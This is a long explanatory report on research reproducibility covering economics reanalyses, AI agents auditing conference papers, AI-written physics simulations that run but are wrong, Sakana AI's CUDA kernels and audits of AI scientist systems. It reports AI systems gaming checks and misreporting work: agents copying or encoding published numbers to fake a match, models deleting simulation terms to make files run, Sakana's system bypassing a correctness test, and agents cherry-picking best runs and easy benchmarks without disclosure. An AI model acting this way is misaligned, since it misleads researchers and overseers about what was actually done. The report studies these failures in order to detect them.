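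Under reanalysis, the average paper lost 29% of its significant results and the median paper 22%. Only 3.6% of papers lost none, and only three papers lost all of them. Readers of a paper that passes should therefore expect some, but not all, of its significant estimates to depend on the authors' choices. Finding out which ones requires reanalysing that paper. Even an estimate that survives every reanalysis can be confounded, because reanalysis cannot adjust for variables the authors never measured.

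### Papers from less strict journals

Brodeur's team says its reproducibility rate may be an upper bound because it covers only journals that enforce data sharing, and mostly papers with public data. Brodeur also looked up 75 articles from 2022 in the *Journal of Development Economics*, which requires data sharing but is not among the twelve journals, and found that 47 had no package of data and code. He wrote to their authors, and seven supplied one.

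It is harder to say whether the selection raises or lowers the 72%. Within the sample, robustness was not clearly linked to whether authors had supplied raw data or cleaning code. Papers whose authors share nothing may or may not be less robust, and nobody can reanalyse them to find out.

The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, drew on a much wider range of papers. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, took a random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They could get the authors' data for only 24% of them. They tested 145 papers, including some whose datasets they reconstructed from the original sources. Of these, 53% reproduced exactly and 72% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the printed figures. For p-values, the allowance was 0.05 either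 way, so a p-value of 0.04 that came out as 0.08 would count as approximately reproduced even though it had crossed the 5% significance threshold.

The results depended heavily on what the original authors had shared:

| What the analysts had | Reproduced exactly | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Original sources only | 11% | 38% |

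The institute's 85% lies between the two figures in the first row, so much of the difference between the projects seems to come from how often authors share their files, and less from how carefully they calculate. The lower rows also show the results of independent rebuilds, which are a harder test than a rerun. A mismatch there may reflect a vague description as much as a wrong number.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, SCORE's robustness study by Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, covered 100 papers. In the programme's replications, 55% of claims produced a significant result in the original direction. The replication rate depends on how success is defined, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports rates from 29% to 75% across thirteen measures, with a median of 49%.

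All of these are far below the 87% that Brodeur's team reports for reanalyses with new data, but the two projects did different things. Only 15 of the institute's reports used new data, and in some of those the new data was a later wave of the same survey or another source for one variable. The rest of the original analysis, including any mistakes, could stay the same.

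## AI agents that rerun conference papers

The Institute for Replication's teams spent an average of 13 days on each paper. A conference that accepts thousands of papers can't spend that long on each one, and in 2026 coding agents did some of the work at two machine learning conferences. The organisers of STAI-X had agents check 36 accepted papers before publication. That summer, volunteers ran their own agents on more than 2,000 papers from the far larger International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

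### The STAI-X audit

Someone who reruns unfamiliar code often can't tell whether a failure is the authors' fault, since the data may be private or the full experiment may take a week. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe an audit that starts with a checklist completed by each paper's authors. For each table and figure of experimental results in the main text, the authors listed the script and command to run, the expected output and running time, and how far a rerun might differ from the printed numbers. They also stated whether the submitted files could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all, and explained any gap. The STAI-X audit thus set the acceptable difference before the rerun, though it let the authors choose it.

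An agent then located the code for each table or figure and ran what it could in at most 30 minutes. Another agent reviewed the record of that check, and a human reviewer approved every request before the authors saw it. A paper with an unresolved request could not appear in the proceedings.

The agents recorded separate answers to three questions about each item:

- *Ran:* did the computation produce new numbers, or new data for a plot? A reduced version of the experiment counted.
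- *Matched:* did the new numbers agree with the paper, within the authors' tolerance? The answer stayed blank if nothing ran. Human reviewers compared the plots.
- *Needs action:* given what the authors had declared, should they explain or repair something?

The first round covered 74 figures and 59 tables.

| | No request to the authors | Request to the authors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced output | 45 | 3 | 48 |
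| Produced no output | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Total | 113 | 20 | 133 |

The three items that ran but still led to a request had mismatched or incomplete output. Most of the 85 that produced nothing led to no request, often because the experiment needed more time or computing power than the audit allowed. One paper gave an estimated running time of five hours for an experiment, so the agent could not have finished it, but the agent still found that the core code was missing and asked for it.

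Keeping the answers apart is fair to authors, who are not at fault for a 30-minute limit. It also means that the first round ended without new numbers, or a request for any, for 68 of the 133 items. A reader who hears that the conference audited every paper and closed every issue could easily assume that someone had reproduced the results.

The 20 requests went to ten papers, and one paper received nine of them. Fourteen concerned missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their manuscripts. After a second round, the agent recommended closing nine requests because the code now ran. It recommended closing another six because the teams had supplied the missing code, although time limits or unavailable inputs still prevented a full reproduction. Human reviewers settled the last five. In one of those, the agent had reported a calculation as missing when it was in another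 file.

Dong and colleagues also tested how much the checklist influenced the agents. On the 39 items from those ten papers, they repeated the first round three times with the authors' answers and three times with a blank form. The agents requested action on 22, 25 and 21 items with the answers, and on 28, 29 and 27 with blank forms. The authors' explanations may have prevented false alarms, or they may have discouraged justified requests. The experiment can't show which happened, because nobody had independently established which requests were justified.

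### A missing square root

Dong and colleagues illustrate the process with a constructed example in which a table gives root mean squared errors of 0.80 for Model A and 0.60 for Model B. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, and it describes how far a model's predictions typically fall from the true values. The authors in the example promise agreement within 0.001, but their script returns 0.64 and 0.36. The agent reports the mismatch, and the author finds that the script omitted the square root. Since √0.64 = 0.80 and √0.36 = 0.60, the corrected script matches the table, and a reviewer closes the issue.

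Here the table was right and the script was wrong. If the authors had pasted the script's output into the table under the same heading, both entries, 0.64 and 0.36, would have been wrong. The rerun would still have matched them exactly, so the agent would have had no mismatch to report.

Model B would still beat Model A, so the comparison within the paper would hold, but a comparison with another paper might be wrong. A rival model with a root mean squared error of 0.70 is better than Model A, whose true figure is 0.80, but it would look worse next to the printed 0.64.

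Anyone could find the mistake by comparing the script with the table's heading, or by calculating the root mean squared error from the models' predictions with a standard function. Sometimes the table alone is enough, because the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the prediction errors, can never be larger than the root mean squared error of the same predictions. If the table also gave Model A a mean absolute error of 0.70, its root mean squared error could not be 0.64.

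The STAI-X agents had instructions to compare the code with the paper's description, so one of them might have noticed the missing root by reading. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built an agent called AuditOwl for this kind of reading. They randomly selected 100 papers from NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, and could retrieve code for 87. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies, mostly incomplete code and differences between what a paper described and what its code did. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't show how many errors AuditOwl missed.

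### The ICML reproductions

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions contest with alphaXiv. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), it ran from 15 July to 2 August and offered $4,000 in computing credits, including a prize for the best falsification. Each participant pointed a coding agent at a paper. The agent tested the paper's main claims one by one and published a logbook of its commands, outputs and findings. An AI judge then read the logbook and gave each claim a verdict.

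*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid), Hugging Face's own account of the contest, reports 1,221 participants, 6,816 logbooks and 2,226 papers. The verdicts are below, with some papers in more than one row.

| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
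| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

A paper needs only one verified claim to count toward the 51%. Many claims stayed inconclusive because the authors had not released their materials or because the agents tested them only on a small scale, so the other 49% of papers do not necessarily have wrong results.

"Verified" also covers several kinds of test. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the instructions for participating agents, requires an agent that finds no code to attempt an independent reproduction. It also lets the agent replace the paper's AI model with a similar open one, unless that model is the paper's own contribution. A verified claim may therefore have passed a rerun of the original code, a rebuild from the paper's description, or an experiment on a different model, and only the logbook shows which.

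The instructions reserve the label "toy" for tests of reduced scale or scope, and a toy result earned one point instead of two. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, examined a paper about running language models more efficiently by splitting the work between the cloud and local devices. According to the logbook, a commercial model solved seven of the ten maths problems it was tested on. That result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and accuracy on maths problems is a poor guide to efficiency anyway. JIghomena rightly counted the results as toy-scale.

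Small tests can also give a false pass. The errors that Abid lists as confirmed include counterexamples that appear late in an experiment and that shorter experiments had missed. An agent that stopped early to save money would have reached the same conclusions as the original papers.

### Conflicting verdicts and a false accusation

Different teams often tested the same claim and got opposite verdicts. In a reply to a post by ProCreations, another user counted 405 claims across 240 papers that the same AI model had judged verified in one logbook and falsified in another.

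One of these claims is a mathematical corollary that is supposed to hold for a range of values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested 2/3 in 60 settings, found that the corollary failed there, and received the verdict "falsified". Another participant's agent tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, attributed a near miss at 0.66 to slow convergence, and received "verified". Both logbooks may record their experiments accurately, but if the corollary fails at 2/3, it is false as stated, however many smaller values satisfy it.

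The user who did the count concluded that "the verdict field describes the logbook, not the paper." That seems right, and it makes the share of falsified claims hard to interpret. The 11% for conflicts is probably also too low, because a paper examined by only one team can't have conflicting results.

Falsified claims earned the same two points as verified ones, so the scoring did not reward agreement with the paper, but it did reward volume. The two leaders had 363 and 352 logbooks in the 19-day contest, about 19 a day each, which can't have left them much time to read what their agents had written. Hugging Face promised that its staff would review the winners' logbooks.

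Without such a review, an agent's mistake can become a public accusation. Dong and colleagues recount a case in which the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper's result was wrong because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. In a hypothetical example, if the paper gives 1.5 seconds and the agent measures 1,500 milliseconds, the results are identical, but a program that compares only the numbers finds a thousandfold difference.

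Other findings held up. Authors confirmed several errors and began corrections. Abid's list of confirmed errors includes a flawed theorem and code that trained a model to minimise a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory. In another case, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long, distorted an evaluation. Simply rerunning the code would have repeated the last two errors.

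An agent's failure to rerun a paper's code doesn't necessarily mean the code is faulty. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. For 211 of the tasks, the team had already run the code three times and obtained identical results. The other ten lacked necessary data or code. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, got about 93% of the 211 right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got about 60%. Codex often stopped at a missing package or at a file path that existed only on the original author's computer, problems that Claude Code fixed every time.

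The earlier calculation with an invented reader shows what this does to the evidence. The reader gave a result a 0.6 probability of being right, and a failed rerun lowered it to 0.27. That assumed a checker who almost always gets a match when the result is right. Suppose instead that the checker is an agent that matches only 60% of right results, and that its chance of matching a wrong one falls in proportion, from 0.80 to about 0.51. Then

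P(right | no match) = (0.40 × 0.6) / (0.40 × 0.6 + 0.49 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.436 ≈ 0.55.

An AI agent's failure to rerun a paper's code is very weak evidence against the paper. Newer agents presumably fail less often, but until somebody measures how much less, a failed run is mainly a reason to check the log.

### Matches from saved results

A match can be just as uninformative, for example when the agent only recalculates a table from results that the authors have already saved. Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, call this "last-mile reproduction". Their agent, Artisan, receives a software engineering paper, its code and data, and a table with the digits blanked out, and has to write a script that regenerates the table. Baek and Pradel tested it on 60 tables from 23 papers that one of them had first reproduced by hand, and it succeeded on 44. Of the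 successful scripts, 24 repeated as much of the experiment as possible and 20 did only last-mile reproduction.

Baek and Pradel accept last-mile scripts because some full experiments take hundreds of hours. Such a script would catch a typing mistake in the table, but it can't show that the experiment produced the saved numbers. For five of the tables that Artisan failed to reproduce, the saved results matched the paper, but rerunning the code gave different results.

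In the STAI-X experiment, one paper's authors wrote in the checklist that a table should be assembled from saved results. All three agents given the completed checklist did only that. One agent given a blank checklist traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data. Its recalculated values also matched the table, but the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. Following the authors' instructions had led the other three agents to miss this discrepancy.

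The starting point also matters when people do the checking. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the *Psychological Science* articles they worked on when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data.

### Numbers copied from the paper

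An agent can also produce a match by copying the published numbers instead of calculating them. During Artisan's development, an agent that had the complete table encoded it as a string of letters and digits and wrote a script that decoded the string. Baek and Pradel therefore blanked out the digits, but agents found the numbers elsewhere. In a sample of 30 scripts that copied, 12 took the numbers from results files supplied with the code, 7 took them from the stored outputs of the authors' notebooks, 7 converted the paper to text and copied the table, 3 worked the numbers out from the surrounding prose, and 1 downloaded a preprint.

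Baek and Pradel therefore added a second AI model that reads each matching script and rejects it if it only copies. When they ran Artisan without this model, the output of 48 scripts matched the paper, but 21 of those scripts were copies. With the model, only 2 of 46 matching scripts were copies. The model still accepted 3 of the 30 sampled copies.

Copying a paper's numbers is hardest to excuse when no result can be calculated. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, ten tasks have missing data or code, so the correct answer is that the result can't be reproduced. Claude Code and Codex gave that answer every time when they had only the files. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the published papers, accuracy on these tasks fell because the agents tended to take the expected numbers from the paper. Over three runs, Claude Code's accuracy was 63.3% (11 of 30 answers wrong) and Codex's was 90% (3 of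 30 wrong).

Across all 221 tasks, however, having the paper raised average scores from 93.4% to 94.5% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 65.4% for Codex. Someone who compared only these averages would choose to supply the paper, even though the agent would then sometimes confirm results it cannot check.

Reruns that actually calculate the numbers are still useful for finding discrepancies between a paper and its files. With Artisan's help, Baek and Pradel found 20 discrepancies in 13 of the 23 papers, all of which held a badge for reusable code and data. In nine cases, the public files differed from those used for the paper. Five were copying errors, four were rounding errors, and only two were errors in the files themselves. One table printed 1.15 where the files gave 0.15. Authors confirmed 14 of the 16 cases Baek and Pradel reported to them, though five of the 14 were in papers Pradel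 had co-written.

### Rebuilding an analysis without its code

An agent can't copy a result it has never seen. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had agents write new analyses for 48 social science papers that the Institute for Replication had classified as fully reproducible. They worked in steps:

1. An AI model extracted a description of the methods from the paper, leaving out all results.
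2. Another step produced empty copies of the paper's tables, with only the row and column labels.
3. An agent received the description, the empty tables and the original data, but neither the paper nor its code. It wrote a program to fill in each table.
4. Ordinary software compared the new numbers with the published ones, cell by cell.

Kohler and colleagues also checked whether agents had opened forbidden files or typed in numbers without calculating them. In earlier versions of the experiment, agents had often copied results when they could see them.

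The best agent matched the original sign (positive or negative) for 91% of the regression coefficients it produced. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. Over 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values. These percentages exclude the coefficients that the agent failed to produce, about one in seven.

Like any independent rebuild, this one is a harder test than a rerun, and it would expose the missing square root in the altered table. An agent that had the predictions and a column headed "root mean squared error" would calculate 0.80 and 0.60, which don't match the printed 0.64 and 0.36. The agent would probably repeat an error in the data file, though, as the rebuilt script for the four ages did.

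A disagreement is harder to interpret. Kohler and colleagues had another AI model trace each one to its source, and the model attributed the largest share to papers that described their methods incompletely or wrongly. Human auditors agreed with only 33 of the 49 such attributions they checked, so the exact shares are uncertain. Many of the largest gaps came from mismatched units, as at ICML. For example, one paper reported amounts in dollars while the data file held them in cents.

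Agents' results also varied between runs. When Kohler and colleagues had two agents repeat 20 papers, between 25% and 32% of the coefficients they compared differed by more than 1.96 standard errors from one run to the next. A single rebuild that doesn't match a paper is therefore weak evidence against it. Several rebuilds that match one another but not the paper would be much stronger evidence, unless they all relied on the same wrong guess.

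In one of the papers, the agents had to identify Democrats in data that used a numerical code for each party. The paper did not give the code for Democrats. One agent assumed it was 100 and another assumed it was 200, and both programs ran without an error. Kohler and colleagues could establish that 200 was correct because they had kept the paper's original program to compare against.

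## AI-written programs that run and give wrong results

Kohler and colleagues could check their agents' work against each paper's original program. When an AI model writes a program for a new problem, there is no original to compare it with, and people often accept the program because it runs. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI research tools by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), lists code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm as a typical failure in the field. Researchers have since measured how often this happens in physics simulations. A company's speed tests in 2025 went wrong instead because the test itself was faulty.

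### A rod that heats up at once

Engineers predict how heat spreads through an object by solving a differential equation. For a thin rod it is

ρc ∂T/∂t = ∂/∂x (k ∂T/∂x)

Here T is the temperature, k is the conductivity, and ρc is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre by one degree. The left side describes how fast each point warms up, and the right side describes the net heat flowing in from its neighbours. The engineer must also supply the starting temperature and the boundary conditions, which describe what happens at the ends.

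MOOSE, a widely used open-source simulation program, solves such equations by dividing the physical body into small pieces. Users write an input file rather than typing in the equation. The file lists ready-made objects, each of which adds one term or one boundary condition. One object adds the left side of the rod equation and another adds the right.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which an AI model was asked to simulate a steel rod as its temperature changed. If the input file for MOOSE, the simulation software, lacks the object for the time derivative in the heat equation, the equation becomes 0 = ∂/∂x (k ∂T/∂x). This equation is also valid, but it describes the rod after its temperature has stopped changing. MOOSE solves it in a single step and reports no problem.

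In a hypothetical example, a one-metre carbon steel rod starts at 0 degrees, and one end is suddenly held at 100 degrees while the other stays at 0. After an hour, the middle should be at about 9 degrees. The file without the time term gives 50 degrees, whether after a second or an hour.

In another example, the request was for a surface that cools in the surrounding air, but the model fixed the surface at the air's temperature, which caused an error of about 80 degrees near that edge. A third file had a conductivity of 0.3 instead of the requested 3, and a fourth had no heat source. All four simulations finished normally.

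GPT-4 made such mistakes in *Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs* (2023). It used a diffusion equation for a problem about sound waves. In another problem, it held a quantity at 1 at both ends, although nothing was supposed to flow through them.

### Comparing the file with the request

Because each MOOSE object stands for a known piece of mathematics, ordinary software can work out which equations a file will solve without running it. Song and colleagues built a procedure on this:

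1. An AI model reads the request and lists the physics it calls for: the terms of the equations, the boundary and starting conditions, the coefficients, and whether anything changes over time.
2. The model writes the MOOSE file from this list.
3. Software looks up every object in the file in a table of MOOSE objects and draws up a second list, of the physics that the file contains.
4. The software compares the two lists and calculates a score from 0 to 1, in which serious mistakes weigh more.
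5. If the score is below 0.85, the model receives the list of differences and corrects the file, at most twice.

To test the procedure, Song and colleagues wrote 220 requests in plain language, on subjects such as heat, elasticity and flow through porous rock. An expert wrote a correct file for each, and the final scores come from comparing the AI's file with the expert's.

One request concerns two substances, v and u, in a tube one metre long. At the start, v is 10 everywhere. It spreads out and decays, and its ends stay at 10 and 0. There is no u at the start, but u forms wherever there is v, and it spreads out too. It stays at zero at the left end, and none of it passes through the right end. The simulation should cover three seconds. If D measures how fast the substances spread, the equations are

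∂v/∂t = D ∂²v/∂x² − 0.5v

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² + 0.5v

A model that wrote the file directly from the request left out the +0.5v term in the second equation, so nothing in the simulation produced u. It also held u at a fixed value at the right end. The file ran, but if that value was zero, u stayed at exactly zero throughout. With D equal to 1, u at the right end should have reached about 0.79.

The file scored 0.62. After the software reported the missing term and the wrong boundary condition, the model corrected both, and the score rose to 0.98. A person who plotted u might have noticed the flat line in this case, but a plot for a rod with a tenth of the right conductivity would look like that of any other warming rod.

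### How often a running file was wrong

Song and colleagues compared two ways of repairing the files. In one, the model received only MOOSE's error messages. In the other, it received the differences between the equations in its file and those in its own list. The percentages below are shares of all 220 requests.

| Model | Error messages only: ran | Ran but wrong | Equation feedback: ran | Ran but wrong |
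|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2% | 40.0% | 91.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 40.0% | 86.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.1% | 39.1% | 87.7% | 27.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 35.0% | 80.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.8% | 28.2% | 85.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.5% | 21.8% | 63.2% | 19.5% |

When the models were given only error messages, about half of the files that ran were wrong for five of the six. GPT-4.1-mini looks best in the second column only because so few of its files ran, and about 86% of those were wrong. For these models, a file running was very weak evidence that it solved the right problem. All six date from 2025 or the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better.

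The 40% depends on two definitions. A file counted as running if MOOSE finished normally, if it began solving before the first error, or if no error appeared within two seconds, so some files counted as running may have failed later. A file counted as wrong if it scored below 0.85, and the percentage would change with a different cut-off.

Even when DeepSeek's model also received extracts from the official MOOSE documentation, 38.2% of its files ran but were wrong, so lack of familiarity with MOOSE does not explain much of the problem.

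The way the models repair files partly explains this. If an object refers to a material property that the file never defines, a model can get rid of the error message by deleting the object, which also removes part of the physics. In one elasticity problem, a model told to review its file and fix any problems removed the objects for stress, and the file's score fell from 0.61 to 0.

Song and colleagues also tested this pressure on 20 difficult requests by asking DeepSeek's model for the simplest file that MOOSE would accept. The number of files that ran rose from 4 to 16. One request was about carbon soaking into a two-dimensional steel part while the part cools in oil. The file that ran left out the carbon and the oil and described a one-dimensional line.

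This matters for reruns too. The better agent in the last section repaired missing packages and file paths, which are harmless changes. But an agent allowed to edit anything to get a paper's code running could also delete part of the analysis, so readers of its report need a list of its changes.

### What the comparison misses

Song and colleagues tested their score by introducing errors into correct files and running both versions. Every simulation in the 30 pairs finished normally, so running the files alone would have revealed none of the errors. The score fell clearly when a term was missing or a boundary value was wrong, but it could stay close to 1 when a coefficient was wrong, even if the computed temperatures or concentrations were far off.

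A simplified score for the rod shows why. The time term has a weight of 4, the conduction term 3, the type of each of the two boundary conditions 2 and the value of the conductivity 1, for a total of 12. A file without the time term scores 8/12, or 0.67, and goes back for repair. A file with a conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3 scores 11/12, or 0.92, and passes, although heat spreads ten times too slowly.

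Of 766 imperfect files that the models wrote without feedback, 12.5% had only errors of this second kind, and those files scored 0.94 on average. The other 87.5% had at least one error in the structure of the equations. That 87.5% is not a detection rate, because the 766 files appear to be only those that the comparison had marked down, which would leave out files whose only errors were ones it cannot detect.

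To detect wrong values, Song and colleagues added a second comparison that looks only at coefficients and material properties. They could apply it to 176 of the 220 files from one experiment, and 32 of those had a good structure but many wrong values. When they gave a model the list of mismatches for 22 of these files, the average share of correct values rose from 32% to over 98%.

This second comparison may be needed more than the main results suggest. All three leading models scored lower on coefficients with equation feedback than with error messages only. Sonnet, for example, scored 0.63 with the feedback and 0.75 without it. Some of the drop may be a measurement error, because the software sometimes misses a coefficient that the file stores under a name. Still, equation feedback is a mixed improvement, since the models get more of the terms right but more of the coefficients wrong.

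The comparison has a more basic weakness in everyday use, when no expert has written a correct file and the software uses the AI model's own list instead. If the model misread the request and listed a fixed temperature where the engineer wanted air cooling, the AI-written file will match the list and get a high score. The engineer can catch this by reading the list, which is much shorter than the file. The comparison also doesn't check whether the pieces of the object are small enough for an accurate solution, or whether the solution agrees with measurements.

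### Sakana AI's speed-ups

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used AI models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The models translated operations from PyTorch, a common machine learning toolkit, into kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips. They then produced variants and used the best ones as starting points for more.

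*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claims that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch and that kernels could be up to five times faster than existing CUDA code. Sakana also reported that multiplication by a diagonal matrix ran about 57 times faster, but gains for whole neural networks were much smaller, such as 1.24 times for an image-recognition model. The company had already thrown out some early results because the system had cheated by reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

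Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of them found that the system had "essentially marked its own homework". The program that measured the kernels did not properly check whether their answers were correct, so a kernel could get a high score without doing the required computation.

Sakana acknowledged this in a statement quoted by Halfacree, writing that its system had "in a number of cases" been able to avoid the check for correctness and could also exploit weaknesses in the tasks. The company apologized to its readers. It had already made the measuring program stricter, and it promised a revised paper. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, the chief executive then told Nikkei Asia that he expected gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level".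 That means kernels between 1.1 and 2 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with the 10 to 100 times Sakana had first announced.

### Replacing the test

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (revised September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues look for faults in KernelBench, a widely used public set of 250 tasks for AI-written kernels. They ran new experiments on 200 of the tasks and found several ways to score well without writing a good kernel.

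Some tasks compared the kernel with a needlessly slow PyTorch program. Multiplying a table of numbers by a diagonal matrix only requires multiplying each row by one number. A program that treats the diagonal matrix like any other also does all the multiplications by zero. With 1,000 rows, it does 1,000 times as many multiplications as necessary. On this task a new kernel was 51 times faster than PyTorch. Its answers were right, but a sensible rewrite of the PyTorch program would have achieved most of the gain. The 57-fold gain in the February announcement was for the same kind of operation and may have had the same cause.

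In other tasks the right answer hardly depended on the input. One ended with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. This list had only one number, so its share was always 1. One kernel skipped the long calculation before the softmax and simply returned 1, and it was 123 times faster than PyTorch. In tasks where every right answer is close to zero, a kernel that returns only zeros may pass, and it certainly will if the answers all lie within 0.01 of zero and the test allows an error of 0.01.

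Lange and colleagues excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks for reasons like these. The average speed-up of their new kernels fell from 3.13 to 1.49, which is inside Ha's range. Since the kernels were new, the 1.49 does not measure how fast the February kernels were.

Their replacement test, robust-kbench, tries each kernel on several inputs and starting states and times it in more than one way. Its tasks come from real neural networks and include calculations used in training. The best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, but some were fast only for the input size the system had practised on.

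AI models also screen the kernels before the test on the chip. They judged numerical errors correctly about 73% of the time on a balanced set of 30 examples, where guessing would give 50%. They can therefore save computer time but are a poor substitute for comparing the numerical results.

In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) use a check that does not depend on the test program. They calculate the shortest time a task could take from the amount of data and arithmetic involved and the chip's maximum speed. If a task requires reading 4 gigabytes and the chip can read at most 2,000 gigabytes a second, the task must take at least 2 milliseconds. A kernel that finishes in 0.5 milliseconds has read at most a quarter of the data, whatever the test program reports.

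This check misses a kernel that skips work but stays above the limit, so Hari and colleagues also give an AI model a description of the work the kernel should do and have it review the code. Without these checks, their reported speed-ups would have been up to 1.9 times too high.

### A wrong program or a faulty test

The MOOSE file for the steel rod accurately solves the wrong problem, and the remedy is to correct the file. In Sakana's case, the main fault was in the test. Correcting one kernel would not have helped much, because the system would have kept producing others that exploited the same weakness. Sakana had to repair the test and measure again. A faulty test can also make a correct program look better than it is, as the diagonal matrix shows.

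Searching for the best result makes a small fault in a test much worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system writes 1,000 kernels. Of these, 990 do the work and are at most twice as fast as PyTorch, while ten skip the work and appear to be 50 times faster than PyTorch. A kernel checked at random has a 99% chance of being one that does the work. But the system keeps the fastest kernel, so it will always present one of the ten.

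The same mechanism connects the two cases. A model that repairs a simulation until MOOSE accepts it is also working towards a test, and "it runs" is a faulty test of whether the equations are right. That is how the carbon disappeared from the steel. (Selective reporting by AI scientist systems is a different problem again, since it can happen with correct programs and sound tests.)

Rerunning finds neither kind of error. Running the rod file again gives 50 degrees in the middle, and timing Sakana's kernels with the original measuring program should give roughly the original speed-ups. A codechecker following CODECHECK's rules could have certified both. To check the rod, an engineer could compare the file's equations with the request, or first try a case with a known solution, as Clementi and Barba did with their silver sphere. Comparing the kernels' answers with PyTorch's on new inputs, using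 a measuring program that Sakana had not written, was enough to find their errors.

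## Audits of AI scientist systems from papers, code and logs

The AI-written simulations in the last section solved the wrong equations, and Sakana's kernels exploited a faulty test. Even when the program and the test are correct, a paper can mislead by reporting only the best of many runs. AI scientist systems can easily do this because another run takes only computer time. The final script contains no record of the unreported runs.

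### The best of 20 runs

Suppose an image classification method averages 80.0% accuracy over all possible seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between runs. A system runs the method with 20 seeds and reports the highest score.

The best of 20 scores is below a given value only if all 20 are. The median best score is therefore the value that a single run falls below with probability 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 0.966. In a normal distribution, this value is 1.82 standard deviations above the mean, so the median best score is 80.0 + 1.82 × 0.5 ≈ 80.9%. The expected best score is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which also rounds to 80.9%.

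The extra 0.9 points can make the worse method look better. If a rival method's true and reported accuracy are both 80.5%, the rival is better. Yet the best of 20 runs of the first method would beat 80.5% about 97% of the time, compared with about 16% for a single run.

Rerunning the final script with the stored seed gives 80.9% again, as in the paper, and the script has no bug for a code reviewer to find. Of the files the system leaves behind, only the log of the 20 runs shows that 80.9% was the top of a range centred on about 80.0%. A checker with enough computing time could run the script with ten new seeds and find a lower average, but that goes beyond a rerun and wouldn't show how the published score came about.

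*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case study called InnovationEval, in which AI agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. The task did not allow this selection, and without it little of the claimed improvement remained.

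### Four faults in two systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) provide the most detailed study of such faults in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 (the successor to a system from Sakana AI). A machine learning workshop had already reviewed papers by The AI Scientist v2, and at least one had passed peer review.

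Luo and colleagues invented a task that no AI model could have memorised. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The team then looked for four faults.

*Choosing easy benchmarks.* The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets, which the team had given random names to hide their difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and did not favour easy datasets. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, and 18.0% when it could not.

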